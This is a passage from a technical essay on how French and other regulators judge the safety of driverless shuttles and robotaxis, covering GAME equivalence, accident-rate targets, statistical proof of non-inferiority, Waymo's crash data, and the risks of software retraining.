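An applicant can use a reference system to help show that the vehicles and their supporting equipment are safe, but not that the route is safe. The STRMTG considers every route unique, for the same reasons that tramway crossings are hard to compare, and requires a safety analysis of each route, whichever of the three approaches the applicant uses.

Suppose a shuttle has run for three years along a straight avenue in one city, and a second city wants the same model for a route with a roundabout beside a school. The first city's record shows how the shuttle behaves at traffic lights and bus stops, but not how it behaves when children cross at the exit of a roundabout. The analysis of the second route might lead the city to move a crossing or lower a speed limit, or the manufacturer to change the shuttle's settings.

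As with tramway crossings, experience of one clearly identified risk is still relevant. If the first city's shuttles had repeatedly stopped too late for cyclists turning right, the second city would have to consider that risk at its own junctions.

This rule limits how much work a comparison can save. The route analysis is manageable for a shuttle on a 2.5 km loop. But a robotaxi service may cover hundreds of kilometres of streets, and much of its risk comes from the variety of situations on them, which no reference system can cover.

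### When a changed component reopens the file

The GAME principle applies to every modification of an ARTS, however small. A change to one component requires proof for the complete system, which consists of the vehicles, the equipment on their route, and the operating and maintenance rules. This is because safe components do not guarantee safe interfaces, the same reason the STRMTG gives for metros.

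For example, an operator might replace a shuttle's forward radar with a model that has a longer range but reports obstacles a tenth of a second later. At 30 km/h, the shuttle would travel another 0.8 metres before it starts to brake. Whether this matters depends on the braking software and on how close to the road pedestrians walk, so nobody can tell by testing the radar alone.

When only part of a system changes, the applicant has to consider newer standards and operating feedback only for that part. For example, if the applicant installs a new radar but keeps the old doors, only the radar has to be judged against current practice.

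In its guide to GAME for ARTS, the STRMTG recognises only two categories of modification. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's safety evaluation, and it then triggers a new evaluation. Otherwise, the level of safety is unaffected, and the analysis showing this also proves compliance with GAME. Metro operators also have an intermediate category, for changes that affect safety without altering the original demonstration.

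An operator has to know the safety file well to apply this test. Even new seat covers can be a substantial change. One of the STRMTG's sample analyses concerns a fire that starts in a seat covering while an elderly passenger is alone on board, and a fabric that burns faster or gives off more smoke would affect that analysis. An improvement can also be substantial, because the definition requires a changed evaluation, not a lower level of safety.

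### Which French services could be references

Several driverless services now carry passengers in France. Press reports seldom distinguish trial permits from authorisation as an ARTS, but the difference matters because a French reference system must have passed the full ARTS evaluation. A national strategy from the Ministère de l'Écologie describes the country as moving from trial permits to ARTS authorisation.

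The operator beti was due to start a service on 10 March 2025 between the Valence high-speed railway station and the Rovaltain business park, using eight-seat minibuses from the Chinese company WeRide. The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International described the service as WeRide's first fully driverless commercial deployment in Europe. Later that month, WeRide announced that it and beti had a French permit for driverless testing and operation (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *WeRide secures Level 4 autonomy testing permit in France*).

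In November 2025 a free shuttle began running around Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, near Paris, in what Sortiraparis' *Yvelines* (2025) calls a trial. Two minibuses have carried passengers on the A10 motorway since March 2026 and covered 40,000 km in six months, according to Caradisiac's *Première mondiale sur l'A10* (2026). VINCI Autoroutes' *Navette autonome sur autoroute* presents that service as a world first.

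The newest service is in Châteauroux, where two electric minibuses took their first passengers on 2 December 2026 (Ficca, 2026, *Renault fait rouler ses premiers minibus autonomes électriques en France*). They run on open roads, with an operator on board during the first phase (Bouchaala, 2026, *Renault et Keolis font circuler leurs premiers minibus autonomes*). Keolis, the transport company that runs them, called it the first regular autonomous passenger service in France (The Connexion, *Self-driving buses to arrive in France in next six months*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the description of the Rovaltain service as a commercial deployment, unless Keolis regards the earlier services as trials.

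None of these services can be a reference system yet, whatever their legal status, because the oldest will not reach two years of operation until March 2027. If Keolis is right about Châteauroux, and the service there counts as an ARTS, the first French reference for a regular passenger service will not exist until December 2028. Even then, an applicant would have to explain how much of the record dates from the phase with an operator on board.

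Larger projects are planned for about the same time. The Paris region's transport authority plans on-demand shuttles at Paris-Saclay from 2028 and more than 100 vehicles by 2030 (Kapela, 2026, *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome*). Stellantis, Bolt and Pony.ai plan a service in five towns around Paris, also from 2028 (Kapela, 2026, *Des robotaxis attendus en Île-de-France dès 2028*). The companies have to prepare their safety files before then, so most will need another way to show equivalence.

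### An accident rate in place of a reference system

For collisions, the usual substitute is the accident record of vehicles with human drivers. The STRMTG publishes rates that applicants can use, based on police reports from 2015 to 2019. An accident counts as fatal if it kills at least one person within 30 days. The figures cover motorways, national roads, other roads and urban public transport. Those for public transport come from the networks of 52 large urban areas and the Paris region.

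The applicant multiplies each of these recorded rates by 0.2 to get the target for a driverless system. For urban public transport, the target is 2.84 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.2 = 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per kilometre, or one per 176 million km.

| Traffic used for comparison | Recorded fatal accidents per km | Target after correction | Distance per fatal accident at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1.89 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.78 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,650 million km |
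| National roads | 7.92 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.58 × 10⁻⁹ | 631 million km |
| Other roads | 6.31 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.26 × 10⁻⁹ | 792 million km |
| Urban public transport | 2.84 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ | 176 million km |

The factor of 0.2 reflects two policy aims. EU rules on automated vehicles refer to a competent and careful human driver, who should have fewer accidents than the average driver, and the EU also wants to reduce road casualties in the medium term. The STRMTG does not divide the factor between these aims. If the casualty goal accounted for a factor of 0.5, the careful driver would account for the remaining factor of 0.4. Applicants may add safety margins, for example because the system is new.

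The choice of comparison changes the target almost as much as the correction does. An applicant who uses "other roads" instead of urban public transport faces a target 4.5 times as strict. The corrected target for urban public transport, 5.68 × 10⁻⁹, is only 10% below the uncorrected rate for other roads, 6.31 × 10⁻⁹, so a shuttle could meet it while having nearly as many fatal accidents per kilometre as average traffic on those roads.

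An eight-seat shuttle in a town could reasonably be compared with either buses or cars. It carries the public along a fixed route like a bus, but it weighs much less than a full-size bus and uses the same streets as cars. A robotaxi with the same software on the same street would more naturally be compared with cars. The STRMTG lets applicants combine the rates for different road types to match where the system will run. If 80% of a shuttle's distance is on a motorway and 20% on other roads, the combined target is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per km, or one per 1.8 billion km. Applicants may also use other data if they show that the data are recognised, statistically representative and better suited to the service.

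Part of the gap probably comes from how accidents are counted. A collision between two cars on an ordinary road is one accident, but both cars' kilometres go into the total distance. A collision between a bus and a car is also one accident, but only the bus's kilometres count. The road rates therefore understate how often an individual vehicle is involved in an accident, by up to about half if most accidents involve two vehicles. A driverless shuttle among human drivers is counted like the bus, so the road rates are a stricter standard for it than they appear.

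Rates per kilometre also don't account for how many people a vehicle carries. If a city bus carries 15 people on average and a driverless minibus carries three, the minibuses have to drive five times as far to move the same number of people. Even if they meet the target of one fifth of the bus rate, there will be as many fatal accidents per passenger carried as before.

The police hear of almost every road death but miss many injuries. The STRMTG estimates the shortfall by comparing police figures with a register of casualties in the Rhône department, and has applicants increase the rates for non-fatal accidents accordingly. It makes no such correction for urban public transport.

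| Traffic used for comparison | Recorded non-fatal injury accidents per km | Factor for under-reporting | Target after both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 3.89 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ |
| National roads | 9.18 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 | 6.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Other roads | 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 | 7.28 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Urban public transport | 5.77 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ |

This correction raises the number of accidents allowed for a driverless system, because human drivers injure more people than the police record. It also narrows the gap between the comparisons. The recorded rate for urban public transport is 5.4 times the rate for other roads, but the final targets differ only by a factor of 1.6. The choice of comparison therefore matters much more for deaths than for injuries.

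These targets are all averages, so a system could meet one and still be dangerous at a particular junction or in heavy rain. The STRMTG expects the applicant to deal with such cases separately, by changing the junction or excluding heavy rain from the operational design domain.

### Sharing the target among hazards

A target of one fatal accident per 176 million km has to be divided among everything that could cause a fatal collision before the engineer who designs the traffic light detector can use it directly.

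Before dividing the target, the applicant removes the share for accidents that cannot be treated numerically. These are caused by mechanical faults or inadequate mechanical parts, by mistakes in operation or maintenance, and by events that even a competent and careful driver could not avoid, such as another car running into a shuttle stopped at a red light. The applicant handles them with design rules, inspections and procedures. Experts first estimate the share to remove, and the operator later checks the estimate against experience in service. If the estimate is 30%, the target for the remaining accidents is about 3.98 × 10⁻⁹ per kilometre, down from 5.68 × 10⁻⁹.

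Each dangerous situation *i* has a tolerable rate, TFRᵢ, at which the system may cause it. Most dangerous situations do not end in an accident, so the applicant multiplies this rate by FRRᵢ, the probability that the conditions for an accident are present. This is the chance that someone is exposed, multiplied by the chance that the people involved cannot avoid the collision. The sum over all situations must not exceed the target:

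Σ (TFRᵢ × FRRᵢ) ≤ target

One of the STRMTG's worked examples is a shuttle that enters a junction on red while another vehicle approaches on green at up to 50 km/h. It rates the possible collision as fatal, estimates that the exposure exists for 1 to 10% of operating time, and considers the collision hard for the other driver to avoid. The table uses that case and two others, with invented numbers:

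| Dangerous situation | Someone exposed | Collision not avoided | FRR | Share of target, per km | Tolerable rate (TFR), per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle enters a junction on red | 5% | 90% | 0.045 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shuttle does not detect a pedestrian | 2% | 50% | 0.010 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Shuttle drifts into the oncoming lane | 10% | 50% | 0.050 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

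The shares add up to 3.9 × 10⁻⁹, just within the target. The shuttle may enter a junction on red at most once every 25 million km and drift into the oncoming lane at most once every 125 million km. The applicant can relax these limits by changing the surroundings. If the city bans turns at the junction so that half as many vehicles cross the shuttle's path, the FRR falls to 0.0225 and the tolerable rate for running a red light doubles.

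The method is stricter than it appears from the target alone, because the accident rates include only fatal collisions, while the calculation includes every collision that could be fatal, many of which would cause only injuries.

The applicant then divides each tolerable rate among the functions whose failure could cause the situation. For the red light, these might be detecting the signal, planning the stop and braking. The applicant can add their rates only if the functions are independent. If a fault in one function causes a fault in another, the applicant counts only the first fault. Independence is harder to check when a single neural network detects both traffic lights and pedestrians, because one weakness can affect several rows of the table.

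Finally, each function's allowance covers both failures and functional insufficiencies. A failure occurs when a component stops working properly, such as when a camera breaks. A functional insufficiency occurs when every component works as designed but the system does not handle the situation correctly, such as when the software misreads a red light against a low sun. If the allowance for detecting signals is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per km, the applicant might assign 0.4 × 10⁻⁸ to failures and 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to insufficiencies.

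As on the railways, standards translate the first of those numbers into a safety integrity level for the equipment, which sets a calculated rate for random breakdowns and requires a strict development process for the software.

The second number, the rate of functional insufficiencies, is much less precise, and the STRMTG says that it speaks of a rate only for convenience. The applicant has to show that analyses, checks and tests under a standard such as ISO 21448 have reduced the insufficiencies far enough. In a vehicle that relies on learned perception, misread scenes are likely to cause more dangerous situations than broken cameras, so the calculation is probably most exact for the smaller part of the risk.

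There is too little accident data to set a target for some hazards, such as a fire on board. For these, the applicant uses severity, exposure and avoidability to classify each risk as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. A tolerable risk may remain only if reducing it further would call the system's existence into question, and the operator must monitor it. This is close to the ALARP test, although it is part of a procedure named after equivalence.

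### Whether this is still an equivalence argument

An applicant who meets the accident target has legally satisfied the GAME principle, because Article R. 3152-2 concerns levels of safety and the target comes from the safety of existing traffic. The target is stricter than equivalence, since it requires a system to be five times as safe as its comparison. This fivefold correction also answers the usual objection that an equivalence argument gives no reason to improve.

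This reasoning, however, lacks most of what defines an equivalence argument. In the tram door example, the old door's record was evidence about the new one. The accident rate of French buses determines how safe a driverless shuttle must be, but it is not evidence of how the shuttle will perform, so the applicant has to prove from the beginning that the shuttle is that safe. There is no reference system to compare the shuttle with, so the applicant cannot list differences and saves no work. The STRMTG accordingly classifies the method as a detailed risk analysis, not a comparison.

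The existing system is still useful as a reference, because a target drawn from real accidents is easier to justify to the public than a number an engineer has picked, and it prevents a project from setting its own standard. But the choice of comparison then becomes the most important decision in the argument, since it can change the permitted number of deaths by a factor of 4.5 for the same vehicle.

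Once the first ARTS has two years of good service, a second can rely on it for a genuine comparison, as new metros rely on older ones. But the evidence for the first system's safety will be a calculated risk and a short record, and any hazard its designers overlooked may also be missing from the second system's file. American predicate chains have the same weakness, but a separate analysis of each route gives an ARTS some extra protection.

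## Using the human driver as the reference

Outside France, most rules for automated vehicles compare an ADS with a human driver, because hardly any country has an earlier driverless service to use as a reference system. Data on human drivers are plentiful, since people drive billions of kilometres a year and the police record many of their accidents. But an engineer cannot list the differences between a person and an ADS the way a tramway builder lists the differences between two trams, so the comparison has to rest on results, either how often each crashes or how each handles the same situation.

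### Which human driver

Police records include everyone on the road, even drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers account for 5% of the distance driven and 40% of the fatal accidents. The other drivers then have 0.60/0.95, or about 63%, of the average rate. An ADS that only matched the average would have about 1.6 times as many fatal accidents per kilometre as those other drivers, so the choice of reference driver greatly affects how safe an ADS has to be.

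Germany's regulation on driverless vehicles, the AFGBV, is inconsistent about this. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, found three different standards in it:

- Section 9, on approving an operating area, allows no significant danger to people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. The reference is the average driver on nearby roads.
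- An annex on testing requires test cases that can show the vehicle to be safer than human-driven ones.
- Sections 4 and 6 have no reference. Operation must not endanger life and limb, and the authority has to revoke a permit if it cannot rule out such danger.

No vehicle in traffic could satisfy sections 4 and 6 as written, and the other two passages differ on whether an ADS must be as safe as human drivers or safer. Nolte and colleagues warn that courts may have to settle what the regulation requires.

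European Union type approval uses a better-than-average driver as the reference. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 treats a risk as unreasonable if, within the automated vehicle's operational design domain, the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The regulation gives accident statistics as an example of evidence, but these describe average traffic, so a manufacturer that relies on them has to correct for bad drivers. This correction is one purpose of the French factor of 0.2.

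In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to write safety principles that ensure authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so a good accident record would not excuse a vehicle that often runs red lights. When Nolte and colleagues reviewed the Act in early 2025, they knew of no implementing regulations.

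The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, identifies them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. UN News (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States among the supporters. Some governments, including Canada's, still have to write the rules into national law.

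In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA acts on defects afterwards. Comparison is used when a manufacturer seeks an exemption from a standard, for example to sell a car without a steering wheel. One ground for exemption, in section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code, requires an overall level of safety "at least equal" to that of vehicles without an exemption. The reference is therefore a vehicle that meets the standards, and the section does not specify how well it is driven.

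| Rule | Reference | What the new vehicle must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| German AFGBV, section 9 | Typical local traffic | No significant extra danger |
| German AFGBV, annex on testing | Human-driven vehicles | Greater safety |
| German AFGBV, sections 4 and 6 | None | No danger to life and limb |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Competently and carefully driven vehicle | No higher overall risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers | Equivalent or greater safety |
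| UN rules of June 2026 | Competent and careful driver | At least the same safety |
| US exemption | Vehicles without an exemption | At least equal overall safety |

A careful driver is a sensible standard, but nobody knows how often careful drivers crash. The American robotaxi company Waymo simulates a driver who is sober and watching the road when a conflict begins, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because no data exist on how far people drive in that state. The published crash comparisons therefore use all drivers, which matches the German local-traffic standard but not the EU, UK or UN rules. The German researchers who timed train drivers in simulators had less of this problem because they could measure qualified drivers directly.

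### What a record without fatal accidents proves

A fleet must drive an enormous distance to show that it meets a target for fatal accidents. If such accidents happen at a steady rate λ per kilometre, the chance of having none in d kilometres is e^(−λd), which is about 5% when λd is 3. Driving d kilometres without a fatal accident therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/d.

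The French target for a system compared with urban public transport is 5.68 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per kilometre. Setting 3/d equal to this gives

d = 3 / (5.68 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 528 million km.

A hundred shuttles that each covered 40,000 km a year would need 132 years.

The figure of 528 million km is a minimum, because it assumes that the fleet has no fatal accidents. After one fatal accident, the fleet would need about 835 million km to support the same conclusion, and after two about 1.1 billion. Even a system whose true rate was half the target would average 1.5 fatal accidents in 528 million km, and its chance of having none would be only 22%.

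Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, still short of 528 million km. It doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crash in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have averaged 1.1 over the same distance, with a 33% chance of none. Waymo's record by itself rules out only rates above 0.06 per million miles, 2.7 times the human rate.

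Regulators cannot wait for hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving before they allow a vehicle on the road. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and to assemble the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

Simulation also makes better use of rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising because the software does not drink or speed, so the second is more informative. But the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it cannot include a kind that only software would cause.

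### Why finding no difference is not enough

A regulator would be wrong to conclude that an ADS is as safe as human drivers just because a study found no statistically significant difference between them. A small study can miss even a large difference. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between driverless Waymo vehicles and cyclists that were serious enough for someone to report to the police. The crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69. The difference is not significant, but the data are consistent with a rate 62% lower than the human rate or 3.7 times as high.

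A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The regulator first sets a margin, the largest excess over the human rate that it will tolerate. The applicant passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. With a margin of 10%, the upper end of the interval has to be under 1.10. Applied to four results from Teoh and colleagues, the test separates cases that a search for differences would confuse:

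| Type of crash | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) | Significantly lower? | Non-inferior at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes serious enough to report | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) | Yes | Yes |
| Running into the vehicle in front | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) | Yes | Yes |
| Being hit from behind | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) | No | Yes |
| Involving a cyclist | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | No | No |

In the last two rows, Waymo's vehicles do not differ significantly from human drivers. The data show that Waymo's vehicles are at most 3% worse for crashes in which they are hit from behind, but allow almost no conclusion about crashes with cyclists.

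*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, reports no statistically significant "disbenefit" in any of 11 crash types. Waymo did significantly better than the human benchmark in some of them, such as collisions at intersections. For the other types, the lack of a significant disbenefit does not establish that the vehicles are as safe as human drivers.

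The margin also determines how far a fleet has to drive. An ADS exactly as safe as human drivers would need about 680 crashes to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% excess. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, that would take about 170 million miles. For fatal crashes, it would take about 31 billion. A 50% margin cuts the requirement to 38 crashes, or 1.7 billion miles for fatal ones, but it would admit a system with 50% more fatal crashes than human drivers.

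The phrase "at least as safe" allows no margin. If a regulator took it literally and demanded an upper limit below 1.0, a system exactly as safe as its human reference would pass only about one time in 20. In practice, a system has to be clearly safer than the reference to meet this standard.

### The driverless crash record

The largest comparison with published mileage is Waymo's own. It covers the 271.3 million miles driven to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

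| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are exact Poisson limits on the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages (about 3, about 183 and about 80), and they ignore any uncertainty in the human benchmark. The count of serious crashes depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown when it cannot obtain the report. Three more serious crashes would double that count but still leave a reduction of about 90%.

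The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers still run into Waymo vehicles far more often than Waymo vehicles run into them, which may explain the smaller reduction.

Peer-reviewed studies covering shorter distances also found fewer crashes. In the study of 56.7 million miles, the reduction in injury crashes at intersections was also 96%, with an interval of 87 to 99%. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. The IIHS study, which did not come from Waymo and is still a preprint, found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries.

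Estimating the human crash rate is harder than counting Waymo's crashes. Companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, including a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo's researchers therefore use only outcomes that the police usually hear about, and raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported cases.

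Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged only 159 of 736 crashes reportable, including the doubtful ones. Two of three researchers had to agree on each case, but the judgement is still subjective. They made no correction for crashes that human drivers should have reported but did not, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

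Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the parts of a city where its vehicles drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's vehicles stayed mostly within San Francisco.

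Waymo's vehicles have 90% fewer injury crashes there on the company's own benchmark and 76% fewer on the IIHS one. For all reportable crashes in San Francisco, the IIHS reduction is only 35%. Both benchmarks show a reduction, but its size differs. If a regulator required a particular reduction, such as the fivefold one in the French target, the same fleet could pass or fail depending on the method.

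Both teams count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, for human drivers and driverless vehicles alike, which avoids the bias in the French road figures. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the lower number would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

A robotaxi often travels with nobody inside, so it has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using NHTSA's crash reports. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers'. The driverless share rose to 44% when Jang left out the empty vehicles, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap.

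That figure concerns how severe a crash is once it has happened and does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer for injuries in general. Having no one on board also does nothing to protect the pedestrians and cyclists a vehicle might hit. Empty vehicles do benefit the public if the trip would have happened anyway, but they are not evidence of better driving.

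*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes crash reports, which show that a crash happened, from studies that also count the distance driven. Only such studies can support a crash rate, and Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage for one. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, the former robotaxi company of General Motors, were or might have been serious enough to report. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not tell whether that record was good or terrible.

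Jang compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. In rear-end crashes above the severity floor, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with 1.0 for human drivers. Left turns across oncoming traffic and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The mix does not show whether a fleet crashes more often overall, since a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix. Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison.

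This evidence is strong for one company's vehicles on city streets without snow, but it does not establish that ADSs in general are safer than human drivers.

### Whether a lower total is enough

All these comparisons measure the total harm to everyone on the road. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that causing less total harm than human drivers is not enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe. Their objections are partly about fairness and partly about law.

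One objection is that total deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. An ADS replaces them all and kills 30 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 65, but pedestrian deaths rise by 75%. The pedestrians do not benefit from the ride and did not agree to the trade. The French rules forbid a similar trade, in which fewer individual accidents make up for more collective ones.

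Another objection is that a good safety record does not excuse negligence. A motorist who runs over someone in a crosswalk cannot use a clean record over the previous 20 years as a defence. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over to the side of the road with the pedestrian underneath. A low crash rate elsewhere would not make that manoeuvre acceptable. NHTSA has historically taken the same approach, looking for specific defects and patterns of incidents rather than weighing a vehicle's total effect on safety. For example, it has overseen a recall of a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

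Crash data leave out some harms. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. None was shown to have injured anyone, but a robotaxi that stops out of caution still endangers people if it delays a fire engine. Eleven of the 74 cases happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, which Koopman and Widen treat as a sign that the burden falls on vulnerable people. The number is hard to interpret because the district also has some of the most emergency calls in the country, and they do not adjust for the number of calls or the distance robotaxis drove there.

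Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that human driving is too dangerous to be a standard at all and points to public transport, which is far safer. It also cites a report that Waymo's vehicles spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft drivers' cars.

Waymo answers that its service would have to increase total traffic by over 80% before crashes rose, which it considers unrealistic. The calculation does not hold, because the effect on crashes depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. If a robotaxi has one fifth of the human crash rate and replaces car trips, it could drive up to five times as far as those cars would have before crashes increased. If its passengers would otherwise have taken the metro, every mile it drives adds some risk. French applicants may not claim credit for people who leave their cars,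 but a full account of risk would have to count people switching both to and from cars.

The argument against Koopman and Widen starts with the number of people who already die on the roads. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the American association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that introducing systems only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. If a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and an ADS in every car would prevent 10% of them, each year of waiting means 4,000 preventable deaths. Those people are as real as the pedestrian under the robotaxi,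 although nobody can name them. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the mistakes on their list.

This argument is strong when the total is lower and fixing the particular fault would keep the system off the road. Usually neither condition is met. A new fleet has driven too few miles to show that it prevents deaths, so its benefit is an estimate, while a fault such as rolling through stop signs is an established fact. Makers can also fix many faults by updating the software while the service continues. After the dragging, Cruise stopped all its driverless operations, which in principle could have led to more deaths. But Cruise had not published the mileage that would have shown whether its fleet was safer than human drivers, so outsiders had no total to compare with the injury.

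The two positions conflict most sharply when a system saves many lives overall and nobody knows how to remove the extra harm to one group. Counting lives favours deployment, and it is hard to justify 35 additional deaths a year to avoid redistributing the remaining deaths. So far the case is hypothetical for Waymo, whose figures show injury crashes down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

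A regulator could require non-inferiority for each group of road users as well as for the total, so that a good total could not hide a higher crash rate for one group. This would take more driving, because each group has fewer crashes to count. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, an operator with 5 million miles would expect about 1.7 injury crashes with pedestrians. Even if it had none, it could not rule out a rate 75% higher than that of human drivers.

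## Whether a software update keeps the safety case of the previous version

Few new driverless services have an older one to use as a reference system, but almost every ADS software release has a predecessor. That predecessor usually drove the same vehicles with the same sensors on the same streets. An equivalence argument between two releases therefore compares systems that are more alike than those most tram builders or device makers can compare.

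A new release could keep the previous version's approval, which would spare the developer another assessment. The distance driven by earlier versions could also count toward the new release's safety record. If the count restarted with each release, no version would stay in service long enough to cover the 528 million km needed to show that it meets the French target for public transport.

### Listing the differences between two releases

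When a programmer edits conventional code, a tool can list every changed line, and engineers can trace which other parts of the program depend on those lines. Changing the timing of the turn signals cannot affect the brakes unless the two functions share data or hardware.

A tool can also list the weights that retraining has changed in a neural network, but an engineer cannot tell from the list which situations the vehicle will now handle differently. Training is also partly random, as Delseny and colleagues point out, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently.

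A toy example shows how retraining for one situation can change another. A network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. One measures how strongly the vehicle ahead is flashing its lights, and the other how much it looks like a large stopped vehicle. The network multiplies the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.5, adds them, and stops the car if the total is at least 0.8. A school bus with its lights flashing scores 1 on both inputs, for a total of 0.9, so the car stops. A parked lorry with hazard lights scores 0.8 and 1, for a total of 0.82, so the car waits behind it unnecessarily.

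The developer retrains the network on parked lorries, and the second weight falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The lorry's total drops to 0.67, and the car now drives around it. But the school bus's total drops to 0.75, so the car drives past the bus too. The developer changed nothing labelled "school bus", and the new training data may not have contained one. Real networks have far more weights, and most of them affect the output for many kinds of scene.

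Waymo's vehicles developed a similar fault in 2025, although it is unclear from the recall filing whether retraining or new code caused it. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles. The ADS already had features to keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that the car was blocking a school bus for which it had stopped. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

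The features for priority vehicles were older than the release, but the fault appeared only with it. A list of changes would have included prediction but probably not school buses. The fault came from an interaction, as with the fast tram door that closes before a slow sensor can react.

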